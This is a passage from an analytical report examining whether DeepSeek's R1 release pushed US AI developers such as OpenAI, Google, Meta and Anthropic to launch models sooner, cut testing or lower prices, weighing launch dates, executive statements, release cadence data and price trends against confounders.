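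Spillover is a serious problem among AI developers because they watch each other closely. Suppose R1 made company A shorten its tests, and company B then shortened its own to keep up. The formula would give zero, even though R1 had caused both cuts.

### DeepSeek's earlier models spoiled the surprise

On 20 November 2024, two months before releasing R1, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of the model online. The company reported that the preview performed about as well as o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised open models soon. DeepSeek announced V3 (2024) on 26 December, with open weights and a price of $1.10 per million output tokens from February.

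The training cost was also already public. In December, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that V3 made it possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. He calculated that Meta had used about 11 times as many chip hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. Investors reacted to similar figures a month later.

Senior people at two American developers had noticed DeepSeek before R1. Amodei wrote that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago (we certainly did)". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told Semafor that DeepSeek's success was the AI industry's "Sputnik moment". He said this more than two weeks before the sell-off of 27 January, so about a week before R1 came out.

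It was still news on 20 January that the finished R1 matched the finished o1, and nobody had foreseen that DeepSeek's app would overtake ChatGPT in the App Store. R1 therefore surprised investors and the public, but only partly surprised the companies whose safeguards this report examines.

This affects the choice of baseline. If company A in the example had cut its testing from 80 days to 60 because it saw the preview, the figure for the end of 2024 would already include part of DeepSeek's effect, and a comparison starting there would miss those 20 days. A baseline from before 20 November 2024 avoids this problem, but the comparison then includes more unrelated changes.

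### One release, two dates

It is uncertain when R1's release began to matter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which measures share returns around releases by five AI developers, lists R1 twice, on 20 January for its release and on 27 January for the market's recognition of it.

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network and found the same two stages. Mentions rose slightly soon after 20 January among AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, but stayed largely flat until the 27th in groups further from the subject. In most groups with enough posts to analyse, activity peaked around 28 January.

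Craig and colleagues describe how health researchers also met this problem when studying a new busway in Cambridgeshire. Interviews and other fieldwork showed that people had used the route before it officially opened, so the researchers chose better dates for their comparison.

The right date to start looking for responses to R1 depends on whose behaviour we are studying. Engineers could react from 20 January or earlier, but most politicians and investors probably had no reason to react until the 27th. Anything that happened between those dates can't be a response to the panic. A short window would miss most changes to safeguards, since testing a model or rewriting a policy can take months, but a longer one would include more changes that had other causes.

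### Other causes in the same weeks

R1's release had an unusual number of confounders, meaning other causes acting at the same time whose effects an observer could mistake for those of the release.

| Date | Event | What it could also explain |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 | Faster launches by Google's American rivals |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump takes office and repeals President Biden's executive order on AI | Weaker safety policies, less regulation |
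| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announce Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion | Faster development at OpenAI |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new executive order on AI | Weaker safety policies, less regulation |
| 10–11 February | Governments meet at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the US and UK decline to sign the declaration | Less official interest in safety |
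| 17 February | Elon Musk's company xAI releases Grok 3 | Faster launches by rivals |
| 24 February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Faster launches by rivals |
| 27 February | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Faster launches by rivals |

The change of government is the hardest to account for because it happened on the day R1 was released, so no choice of time window can separate their effects. If a company loosened its safety policy in April 2025, it may have been responding to DeepSeek, to a president who wanted fewer rules, or to both.

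R1 may have hastened some of the February launches, as well as the release of OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January. If R1 made one American company hurry, and that made a second one hurry, R1 indirectly affected the second company too. In that case, an analyst who treats the first company's launch as an outside cause and subtracts its influence will underestimate R1's effect.

Confounders can also hide an effect. Taboga warns that other news in late January may have offset the fall in share prices as well as added to it, so R1's effect could have been larger than the fall itself. European law could similarly hide an effect on safeguards. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a company preparing for them might have published more about safety than it otherwise would, even while competition pushed it to publish less.

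Financial researchers can reduce this problem by pooling data across releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) measures market movements around many model releases, including R1, so news that coincides with any one release has less influence on the result. Pooling is harder in studies of safeguards because shocks as large as R1 are rare, though Kimi K3 adds another.

### Who could serve as a comparison group?

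The most obvious comparison group is American developers with less to lose from R1, such as Anthropic, which did not yet sell a reasoning model that R1 could undercut. If OpenAI's safeguards weakened after R1's release and Anthropic's did not, that would suggest R1 was a cause.

But Anthropic was also watching DeepSeek and competes with OpenAI, so it was exposed to the release too. Any reaction by Anthropic would make the estimated effect on OpenAI too small. The two companies may also have been changing in different ways before the release, since several of OpenAI's safety researchers had left in 2024. Comparing their earlier trends would help little, because Roth and colleagues point out that such checks often miss real differences. They also note that standard statistical methods can perform poorly when an event affects only a few cases. With only one company in each group, a single manager's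 decision could produce the whole estimated effect.

A second option is to compare safeguards within one company. Competition for speed should weaken precautions that delay a launch, such as long tests for dangerous abilities, more than precautions that don't, such as filters that screen users' requests after release. The company, its managers and the political climate are the same for both kinds, which removes many confounders.

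Even a filter that takes no time requires money and staff, and a company under pressure may cut back on those. It may also improve its filters to make up for shorter tests, and the gap between testing and filters would then overstate the loss of safety. If R1 made managers care less about safety overall, testing and filters would weaken together, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Days of testing and filter quality also have no common unit, so only the direction of change can be compared.

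Developers in other countries are a poor comparison group for measuring R1's effect, because anyone could download the model. Mistral, a French company, faced the same new competitor as OpenAI, but only OpenAI's home country got a new government in January 2025. If European and American developers loosened their safeguards at the same time, American politics would be a less likely explanation, although US policy also influences foreign governments and companies.

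Even an ideal comparison group would show only the effect of adding DeepSeek to an already competitive market, not the effect of competition in general. R1 also combined strong performance with a low price, open weights and a Chinese developer, and a single release can't show which of these mattered. Comparing it with Kimi K3 helps a little in judging the role of price, because K3 was also Chinese and close to the frontier but, as Taboga emphasises, not especially cheap.

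### What each kind of evidence is worth

The formula can't give a reliable estimate of R1's effect because there are so few companies and no clean comparison group. It is still useful for checking claims of an effect, since anyone applying it has to say what would have happened without R1. Any conclusion must rest mostly on evidence about how particular decisions came about.

Social scientists call this process tracing. Craig and colleagues cite a study that used television archives, interviews and sales data to test whether the public debate about a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados had itself put people off buying them. For R1, researchers would look for evidence that managers worried about DeepSeek, brought a launch forward, gave testers less time, and so released a model whose dangers they understood less well. A document or witness may support one of these steps without showing that the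 others happened.

Plans published before 20 January 2025 are the best evidence because they come closest to showing what companies would have done without R1. Companies that made plans in early January had also accounted for what they already knew, including Trump's election, so any later departure from those plans was more likely to have an unexpected cause. That cause could still be an American rival rather than DeepSeek, and companies often miss their own deadlines without any outside cause. Companies also publish plans for launches much more often than for tests, and they seldom announce how many weeks they will spend testing.

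The next kind of evidence is statements that name DeepSeek, such as Altman's promise of better models in the week of the panic. Unlike dates, these statements address the cause directly. But a company may mention a Chinese competitor because it wants lighter regulation, or avoid mentioning one because it has been accused of careless testing. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was already making the comparison with Sputnik before R1 was finished, so later statements of that kind may owe little to R1. A statement deserves more weight if it concerns a specific decision or embarrasses the person making it.

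Anonymous accounts from inside a company rank lower because readers can't check the speaker's position or grievances, but they are sometimes the only source on how much time testers had. A tester may know that the time shrank from months to days without knowing why, so these accounts are better evidence that a change happened than that R1 caused it. Several independent accounts that agree on details can outweigh a polished public statement. Craig and colleagues similarly advise against judging studies by a fixed hierarchy of methods.

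The fact that a change came after R1 is the weakest evidence that R1 caused it. A developer that shortened its tests in March 2025 did so after R1, but also after the inauguration, Stargate, the Paris summit and three major American launches. Timing is much more useful for ruling R1 out as a cause. A company that shortened its tests before 20 November 2024 can't have been responding to R1 or even to the preview.

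## Did US companies launch models sooner?

On the night of 27 January 2025, a few hours after the sell-off, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". In the same post, quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, he promised that "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would launch them earlier than planned. Altman was apparently speeding up launches, as people worried about safety erosion had expected, and giving DeepSeek as the reason.

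Altman did not say which releases he meant or how much earlier they would come. He also had good reason to sound energetic that night, because a Chinese app was ahead of ChatGPT in the App Store. To find out whether any launches came sooner, we have to compare American developers' plans from before 20 January with what they did afterwards.

### The o3-mini schedule

OpenAI had announced the schedule for its small reasoning model o3-mini well before R1. On 20 December 2024 it presented o3 and o3-mini and invited outside safety researchers to test them. It planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, Quartz reported. o3-mini came out on that schedule, on Friday 31 January, although the date also seems to fit the promise made four days earlier.

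On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman posted that OpenAI had "finalized a version" of o3-mini and expected to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", or around 31 January. He also thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model (Windows Central, *It's very good*, 2025).

Wired reported that OpenAI had moved o3-mini's launch forward because of R1, and that staff were working overtime. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeated the claim that OpenAI had brought the date forward. OpenAI maintained that the model came out on its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article about the launch. Before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* had reported that the model was due soon anyway, and not necessarily because of DeepSeek.

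Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a more exact date in mind than the one it announced. If its managers had planned to launch on 6 February, for example, staff might well have worked overtime to launch six days earlier, on 31 January. The launch would still have come "around the end of January", as OpenAI had said in December. Alternatively, the work may have fallen behind after 17 January and staff may have stayed late to catch up. In that case, R1 would have made OpenAI meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed.

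R1 can't have moved the launch by much, because OpenAI already had a final version and was about two weeks from release when R1 came out. The outside tests that Altman mentioned had also taken place by then, so a hurried launch could have cut short only the remaining checks.

The December plan is a slightly imperfect baseline because DeepSeek had already previewed R1, which may have influenced it. Google is at least as likely to have influenced the plan. It had released Gemini 2.0 nine days before OpenAI presented o3, and Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) described OpenAI's announcement as a sign of growing competition with rivals such as Google.

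DeepSeek had a clearer influence on o3-mini after the model's launch. In February 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users more of its intermediate reasoning. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process*, attributed the change to pressure from rivals including DeepSeek. Changing what users see can take only days, so a quick response to R1 is much more plausible here than for a whole model.

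### Deep research came quickly, but o3 came late

OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that does multi-step research on the internet, on 2 February, according to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025). That was six days after Altman's promise. The launch fell on a Sunday, an unusual day to release a product, which is consistent with a hurried decision but does not prove there was one.

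AIwire's *OpenAI’s New Research-Focused AI Agent and Altman’s Open Source Revelation* (2025) presented the launch of deep research as a follow-up to Altman's promise. Its only evidence is that the launch came days after the promise. OpenAI could not have built such an agent in six days, and the model behind it was o3, which OpenAI had presented in December. At most, R1 changed when OpenAI released a nearly finished product. Unlike o3-mini, deep research had no date in the December and January announcements, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it came early.

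OpenAI released the full o3 later than planned, although this was the model to hurry if it wanted to answer R1 with its strongest. In December 2024 OpenAI had promised o3 shortly after o3-mini. On 31 January, the day o3-mini came out, Altman said on Reddit that o3 would take "more than a few weeks" but less than a few months, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. In February OpenAI dropped o3 as a separate product. On 4 April Altman announced a "change of plans" in a post that Willison reproduced, saying OpenAI would release o3 after all, "probably in a couple of weeks". Epoch AI gives its release date as 16 April, two and a half months after o3-mini.

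The April launch is also relevant to the dispute about o3-mini. It came 12 days after Altman said "a couple of weeks", and o3-mini came 14 days after he said the same on 17 January. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that OpenAI launched o3-mini about when Altman had expected.

During the same Reddit session, a user asked Altman how DeepSeek changed his plans for future models. He replied that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", Vice reported. He did not mention launching anything earlier, although he had promised to do so four days before. He accepted one premise of the race model, that the leader's margin had shrunk, but did not confirm the behaviour the model predicts.

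OpenAI was probably not rushing out everything it had, since it withdrew o3, its best reasoning model, two weeks after the panic over R1. R1 could still have put pressure on the company. Without it, o3 might have come even later, or never as a separate product.

### Google and the Brin memo

Google released Gemini 2.0 before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have sped up that release. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025, too late to be a quick reaction to R1 but early enough that Google could have adjusted its schedule in response. Whether Google did so is unclear without a launch plan from before R1 to compare with the March date.

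There is more evidence about the pressure on Google's staff. In late February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the researchers working on Gemini. The New York Times first reported it, and The Verge published the text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Brin wrote that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as a human. He thought Google could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working about 60 hours a week and coming to the office at least every weekday.

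Brin did not mention DeepSeek or any other competitor. He wrote near the end of a month in which xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all launched major models, so he had reason to worry about American competitors. His authority was also uncertain. He had no formal role at Google apart from a board seat, and Fortune, citing the Times, reported that the memo did not change the official policy of three days a week in the office.

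In the memo's "Speed" section, Brin complained that Google's products and internal tools ran too slowly, and that researchers couldn't wait 20 minutes for a small program to finish. He did not ask anyone to launch models sooner or test them for less time. Faster tools might shorten development, but they could also shorten testing without making it less thorough.

The last item in the memo is more relevant to safeguards. Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is a refusal or an evasive answer) and that the company should trust its users. The Verge took this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. Brin did not say which filters he wanted to remove, and some merely annoy people by blocking harmless questions. Still, he told researchers in the same memo that competition was intense and that the products had too many restrictions. That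 is better evidence that competition can weaken safeguards than any launch date at Google, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was the competitor responsible or that the researchers removed anything.

### Meta reacted most and still launched late

Meta's reaction to DeepSeek is the best documented. On 26 January, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's work. Two teams would work out how DeepSeek had trained and run its models so cheaply, a third would look into the training data, and the fourth would consider redesigning Meta's Llama models along DeepSeek's lines (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*). Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might beat even the next version of Llama.

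Meta's spokesperson replied that the company had regularly evaluated all competing models since it formed its generative AI group. That may be true, but setting up four war rooms would be unusual for a routine evaluation.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already said that the next version, Llama 4, could come out in "early 2025". Firstpost's *Mark Zuckerberg-led Meta unveils new Llama 4 AI models* reported that it came out on Saturday 5 April. Shortly before the release, two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Meta had delayed it at least twice. One reason was that the model had done worse than Meta hoped on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that it was less capable than OpenAI's models at natural spoken conversation.

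DeepSeek may even have contributed to the delay, because it influenced Llama 4's design. Earlier Llama models were dense, so they used the whole network for every token. Llama 4 uses a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Meta's staff had argued about this change for more than a year, and DeepSeek's success with it was a key turning point, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*. Siegler's *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake* quotes a CNBC report in which people familiar with the matter said that R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's architecture, while some staff still wanted a dense model.

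It is reasonable to suspect that R1 delayed Llama 4, because changing a model's basic design late in development normally takes time. But neither account says so outright, and poor benchmark results would have been a reason to wait even without R1.

There are some signs that Meta hurried the final release of Llama 4. Many people had expected Meta to present it at LlamaCon, its event later in April, according to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*, but Meta released it on a weekend instead. When users found problems with the versions that other companies hosted, Meta's vice president for generative AI said those companies would need several days to get everything working because Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready". He did not mention DeepSeek. Meta may therefore have launched a few weeks before its latest target, though it had already missed earlier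 ones.

In May 2025, Nusca reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough (*Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

These delays offer little reassurance about safety. Meta waited because its models weren't good enough to compete, and a company can spend months improving benchmark scores without running any extra tests for dangerous abilities. Meta's case does show that a developer can be alarmed by a competitor and still not launch anything sooner. Altman could promise to bring releases forward because OpenAI had products that were almost ready, which Meta apparently lacked.

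### Three launches in eleven days

Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 all came out between 17 and 27 February. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* dates Grok 3's release to 17 February. The release dates could suggest that R1 caused a rush, but they don't establish it on their own.

US companies had little time to speed up development of the models they released soon after R1. Grok 3 came out 28 days after R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 days after. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 alone took almost two months. American companies have more chips, but they also train larger models, so most of the work on these releases must have been done before R1 came out. R1 could have influenced only the last stage, which matters most for safety, when a company decides whether a model is finished and how much more testing it needs.

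GPT-4.5 is the launch most likely to be connected to DeepSeek, since Altman's promise of earlier releases could have included it. OpenAI said at the launch that it was temporarily out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. It may have run short because it launched before it was ready, or because many people wanted to use a large model. There is no other evidence linking the launch date to DeepSeek.

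The only evidence that R1 hastened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release is the timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first "hybrid reasoning" model, meaning it can answer immediately or reason at length first. R1 had just shown how much people wanted a cheap reasoning model, which would have been a good reason for Anthropic to hurry. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, played R1 down in his January essay, whereas Altman promised to speed up.

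Several companies may have launched reasoning models at about the same time simply because OpenAI had shown with o1-preview in September 2024 that the approach worked. If its competitors started or expanded similar projects that autumn, they would have had something to release in early 2025 whether or not DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek also followed OpenAI, and finished before most of the others.

### Releases became more frequent, but not only after R1

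Individual launches can be delayed for many reasons, so it also helps to look at how often companies release models. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models released between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026 by seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
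|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |

The gap between releases was already shrinking before R1, by about a quarter from 2023 to 2024, but it shrank faster afterwards, by about half from 2024 to 2025. At first sight, this supports the view that R1 made US developers less careful.

Segreto warns that the first row mostly reflects the number of companies. If eight developers each release a model every two months, a new one appears about once a week, even if none of them is hurrying. Some of the extra releases also came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this problem because each covers a single company, and they still show that both roughly halved the gaps between their releases in 2025.

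If R1 was the cause, OpenAI should have sped up more than Anthropic, which had less to lose from it. The difference-in-differences formula gives

(52 − 103) − (55 − 116) = −51 + 61 = +10 days

OpenAI's average gap therefore shrank by 10 days less than Anthropic's, which shows no sign of an extra effect on OpenAI, the more exposed company. This comparison could still miss an effect that spread from one company to the other and changed both their schedules. With so few releases, the 10-day difference could also be chance.

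The average gap between launches also doesn't show whether testers had less time, because a company can prepare several models at once. Segreto attributes part of the recent speed-up to companies releasing smaller updates between major models instead of saving improvements for one big launch. With more frequent small releases, each improvement could get as much testing as before, or testers could be constantly short of time.

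A count that leaves out minor versions shows a similar pattern for the same two companies but not for Google. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that between early 2023 and mid-2026, Anthropic roughly tripled its yearly rate of major releases and OpenAI more than doubled its rate. Google's rate stayed nearly flat through 2025 and did not rise until spring 2026. Google faced the same new competitor, and its founder was calling for more effort within weeks of the panic. If R1 had been the main reason for faster launches, it is hard to see why Google would have responded a year late.

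SwiftAlerts focuses on a cause unrelated to DeepSeek: AI tools now help companies build the next model. It acknowledges that the same pattern would result from more money, better management or a decision to release more often, which are also unrelated to DeepSeek.

Technical progress is another possible explanation, and its timing fits better than R1's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability. On those three, a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models, fit the data best. On Epoch AI's main index, which combines many benchmarks, the best available score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI checked that more frequent releases were not making progress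 look faster than it was.

The new trend therefore began four months before R1. A developer whose models improve twice as fast has a new model worth selling twice as often, even without a new competitor. It might also need more time for testing, since each model differs more from the last. This possible need for more testing is a reason to worry about frequent launches, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek caused them.

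### Planned and actual dates

The largest speedup anyone has plausibly attributed to R1 is a few days, for o3-mini, which outside researchers had already tested. Meta and OpenAI both missed earlier targets for their bigger models. In the table, "not established" means no planned launch date from before R1 is available for comparison, although the company may well have had one.

| Model | Plan before R1 | Launch | Evidence that R1 brought the launch forward |
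|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | Launched before R1 | 11 December 2024 | None |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Around the end of January | 31 January 2025 | Moderate for a shift of days: Wired reported one, but OpenAI said the date was the original one |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Not established | 2 February 2025 | Weak: it followed Altman's promise by six days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Not established | 17 February 2025 | Very weak: timing only |
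| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Not established | 24 February 2025 | Very weak: timing only |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Not established | 27 February 2025 | Weak: Altman's promise may have included it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Not established | March 2025 | Very weak: Brin wrote about competition but not about DeepSeek |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | "Early 2025" | 5 April 2025 | None: Meta postponed it at least twice, and DeepSeek's influence on its design may have added to the delay |
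| o3 (OpenAI) | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 April 2025 | None: it came later than planned |

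## Did R1 push prices down?

A company can change a price in a day, so a reaction to R1 should be easier to find in prices than in launch dates. OpenAI could probably have lowered the price of o1 but didn't. It did make small reasoning models cheaper and made one of them free, and R1 probably influenced both decisions.

### What companies charged before and after

AI companies charge software developers per token, with a higher price for the text the model writes (output) than for the text the developer sends (input). On the day o3-mini came out, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, described using it to summarise an online discussion. The model read 18,936 tokens and wrote 2,905, which cost 3.4 cents. The same numbers of tokens would have cost 46 cents with o1 and 1.7 cents with R1. In practice, token counts differ between models because they write different amounts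 of reasoning before answering, and developers pay for that reasoning even when they can't see it.

The table lists prices per million tokens, with the input price before the output price. For Google's Gemini Flash, it lists only Epoch AI's average of the two, in which input counts three times as much as output.

| Model | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | $15 / $60 | $15 / $60 |
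| o1-mini (OpenAI) | $3 / $12 | $1.10 / $4.40, date of the cut unknown |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Not yet on sale | $1.10 / $4.40 from 31 January 2025 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Not yet on sale | $10 / $40 at launch in April 2025, $2 / $8 from 10 June |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | $0.13 (version 1.5) | $0.18 (version 2.0) from 5 February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | $3 / $15 (version 3.5) | $3 / $15 (version 4) |

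Google charged slightly more for its new Flash model than for the old one, but the new model was much better. It correctly answered 62% of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 39% for the May 2024 version of 1.5 Flash. Google had little reason to react to DeepSeek's prices, because it was already cheaper than DeepSeek-V3, which cost $0.48 on the same average.

OpenAI continued to charge high prices at the top of the market. In March 2025, two months after R1, it launched o1-pro at $150 per million input tokens, ten times the price of o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that reasoning models typically cost about half as much as other models in the first quarter of 2025 and 23 times as much in the second. The first-quarter figure seems to rest on R1 alone. Du argues that R1's price proved that OpenAI's prices reflected market power rather than cost. This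 assumes that DeepSeek could make a profit at $0.55 per million input tokens, which is uncertain. Even if R1 did expose a large markup, OpenAI was still able to charge one in April.

OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% on 10 June, almost five months after R1. Its forum notice, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (2025), attributed the cut to more efficient software for running the model: "Same exact model—just cheaper." Neowin (2025) presented the cut as a challenge to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost $1.25 / $10 for shorter prompts (Willison, *o3 price drop*, 2025). Before the cut, then, o3 had been far more expensive than a close American rival.

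### Did OpenAI cut prices twice within days?

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes a much faster reaction. The paper, written in early February, states that OpenAI had "already cut their prices twice in recent days" but gives no source.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to its service for software developers, has two relevant entries between R1's release on 20 January 2025 and the end of that month. OpenAI gave more customers access to o1 on 21 January and launched o3-mini on 31 January. Neither change lowered the price of an existing model.

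However, the list leaves out the cut to o1-mini's price. Shortly after o3-mini's launch, *Reasoning in High Gear* listed o1-mini at $3 / $12 but noted that OpenAI had recently removed the figure from its price page. OpenAI's *o1-mini* page later showed $1.10 / $4.40. In its launch post for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the new model kept the low cost of o1-mini. That would be an odd way to describe a 63% lower price, so OpenAI may already have cut o1-mini's price by then.

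Mercer and colleagues may therefore have counted one real price cut and one cheaper new model, or they may have been wrong. They say they wrote to a tight deadline, and they described o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek although OpenAI had announced it a month before R1. Their claim is too weak to use as evidence of a price war.

R1 does offer a good explanation for why OpenAI cut the small model's price and not o1's. DeepSeek had also used R1's outputs to train smaller models that anyone could download, and Mercer and colleagues note that two of these beat o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning. Latent.Space's *Why o3-mini \*had\* to be free* (2025) argued at the time that small reasoning models were under even more price pressure than full-sized ones.

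### Prices were already falling fast

To tell whether R1 made prices fall faster, we need to know how fast they were already falling. Epoch AI chose several levels of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a science test, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each one. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of 50. In data from 2024 onwards, the median was 200.

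Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens per answer than other models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that avoids this problem by measuring the expected cost of getting one correct answer. By that estimate, the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the MATH-500 test, but only 3.23 a year on the harder AIME 2024.

If a price falls by a factor of *r* a year, it should fall over *d* days by

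expected fall = *r*^(*d*/365)

OpenAI launched o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and o3-mini 141 days later. Input and output prices both fell by a factor of 2.7, with the input price going from $3 to $1.10.

| Yearly trend | Expected fall over 141 days | Expected input price |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23 times (AIME 2024) | 1.6 times | $1.91 |
| 9 times (Epoch AI's slowest) | 2.3 times | $1.28 |
| 24.5 times (MATH-500) | 3.4 times | $0.87 |
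| 50 times (Epoch AI's median) | 4.5 times | $0.66 |
| 200 times (Epoch AI's median from 2024) | 7.7 times | $0.39 |
| **Actual price** | **2.7 times** | **$1.10** |

OpenAI's o3-mini cost more than expected from Epoch AI's median trend, so by that measure there was no extra price drop to attribute to R1. It cost 81 cents less than expected from the AIME trend, and R1 could account for some of that difference. The AIME trend is arguably the better comparison because reasoning models are built for problems like those on the AIME, but it is based on a single test.

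The comparison also understates the fall, since o3-mini was the better model. According to OpenAI, it matched o1-mini in mathematics on its lowest setting and matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science on its middle one. A customer who needed o1's skill in those subjects could pay 13.6 times less per token 45 days after o1 became available to software developers. Even if prices were falling by a factor of 900 a year, they would fall by a factor of only 2.3 in 45 days.

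But R1 can't explain most of that drop. OpenAI had already built o3-mini and presented it in December, and a small model that matches a large one is much cheaper to run. R1 could have affected only the price OpenAI chose for o3-mini. OpenAI's planned price before 20 January is unknown, so there is no way to tell how much R1 lowered it.

To find when the price trend changed most sharply, Du compared a single trend line with separate lines before and after each possible date. The strongest result was for May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 came out at $0.14. The second strongest was for July 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini. Du picked the date with the highest score, but the significance test assumes the date was fixed in advance, so the evidence for that exact month is weaker than it looks.

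Still, DeepSeek may well have helped to start a price war eight months before R1. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* was already describing fierce competition on price and performance in 2024. This supports the view that prices after R1 continued an existing trend, although DeepSeek had probably helped to cause that trend.

### Free reasoning models

The clearest sign of R1's influence is that OpenAI made a reasoning model free. On 31 January it added o3-mini to the free version of ChatGPT. That version had never included a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's app offered R1 for free. Customers had expected o3-mini, but Latent.Space described the free access as a surprise announced in the same week that R1 came out. OpenAI had therefore made the decision before the market panic of 27 January.

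Other companies were giving reasoning models away too. Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for free and had not announced a price. Microsoft made o1 free for all Copilot users a few days before o3-mini's launch, according to the news report *Openai o3 mini launch chatgpt api available now*. Microsoft's decision is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's announcement, because it probably came afterward. Google's free model is a more plausible cause, but it was available before R1, and the timing of OpenAI's announcement fits R1 better.

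Free access affects safety because it lets many more people use a model, and some of them will try to misuse it. *Reasoning in High Gear* reported that o3-mini was the first model OpenAI rated as a medium risk for autonomous misuse, because of its improved coding ability. OpenAI said it had assessed the model's risks the same way as o1's, including through tests by outsiders. If so, free access increased the number of people who might get past the model's safeguards but did not weaken the safeguards.

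### Why Anthropic could keep its price

Before R1, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Willison listed the same prices for Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. If Anthropic had lowered its prices for that model in response to R1, it would have had to raise them again for Sonnet 4 within months.

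R1 was a smaller threat to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 5 times as much as R1 for input and 7 times as much for output, compared with 27 times as much for o1. R1's long reasoning also reduced this price advantage. On a task where R1 wrote seven times as many tokens as Claude, the output cost the same.

Taboga adds that customers also pay for coding tools, connections to their own data, reliable capacity and a supplier they can hold liable, which matters a great deal to banks and hospitals. Switching models also means rebuilding and retesting whatever a company has set up around the old one. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models fairly easily. Between May and September 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open ones that performed about 90% as well. Closed models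 still handled roughly 80% of the tokens.

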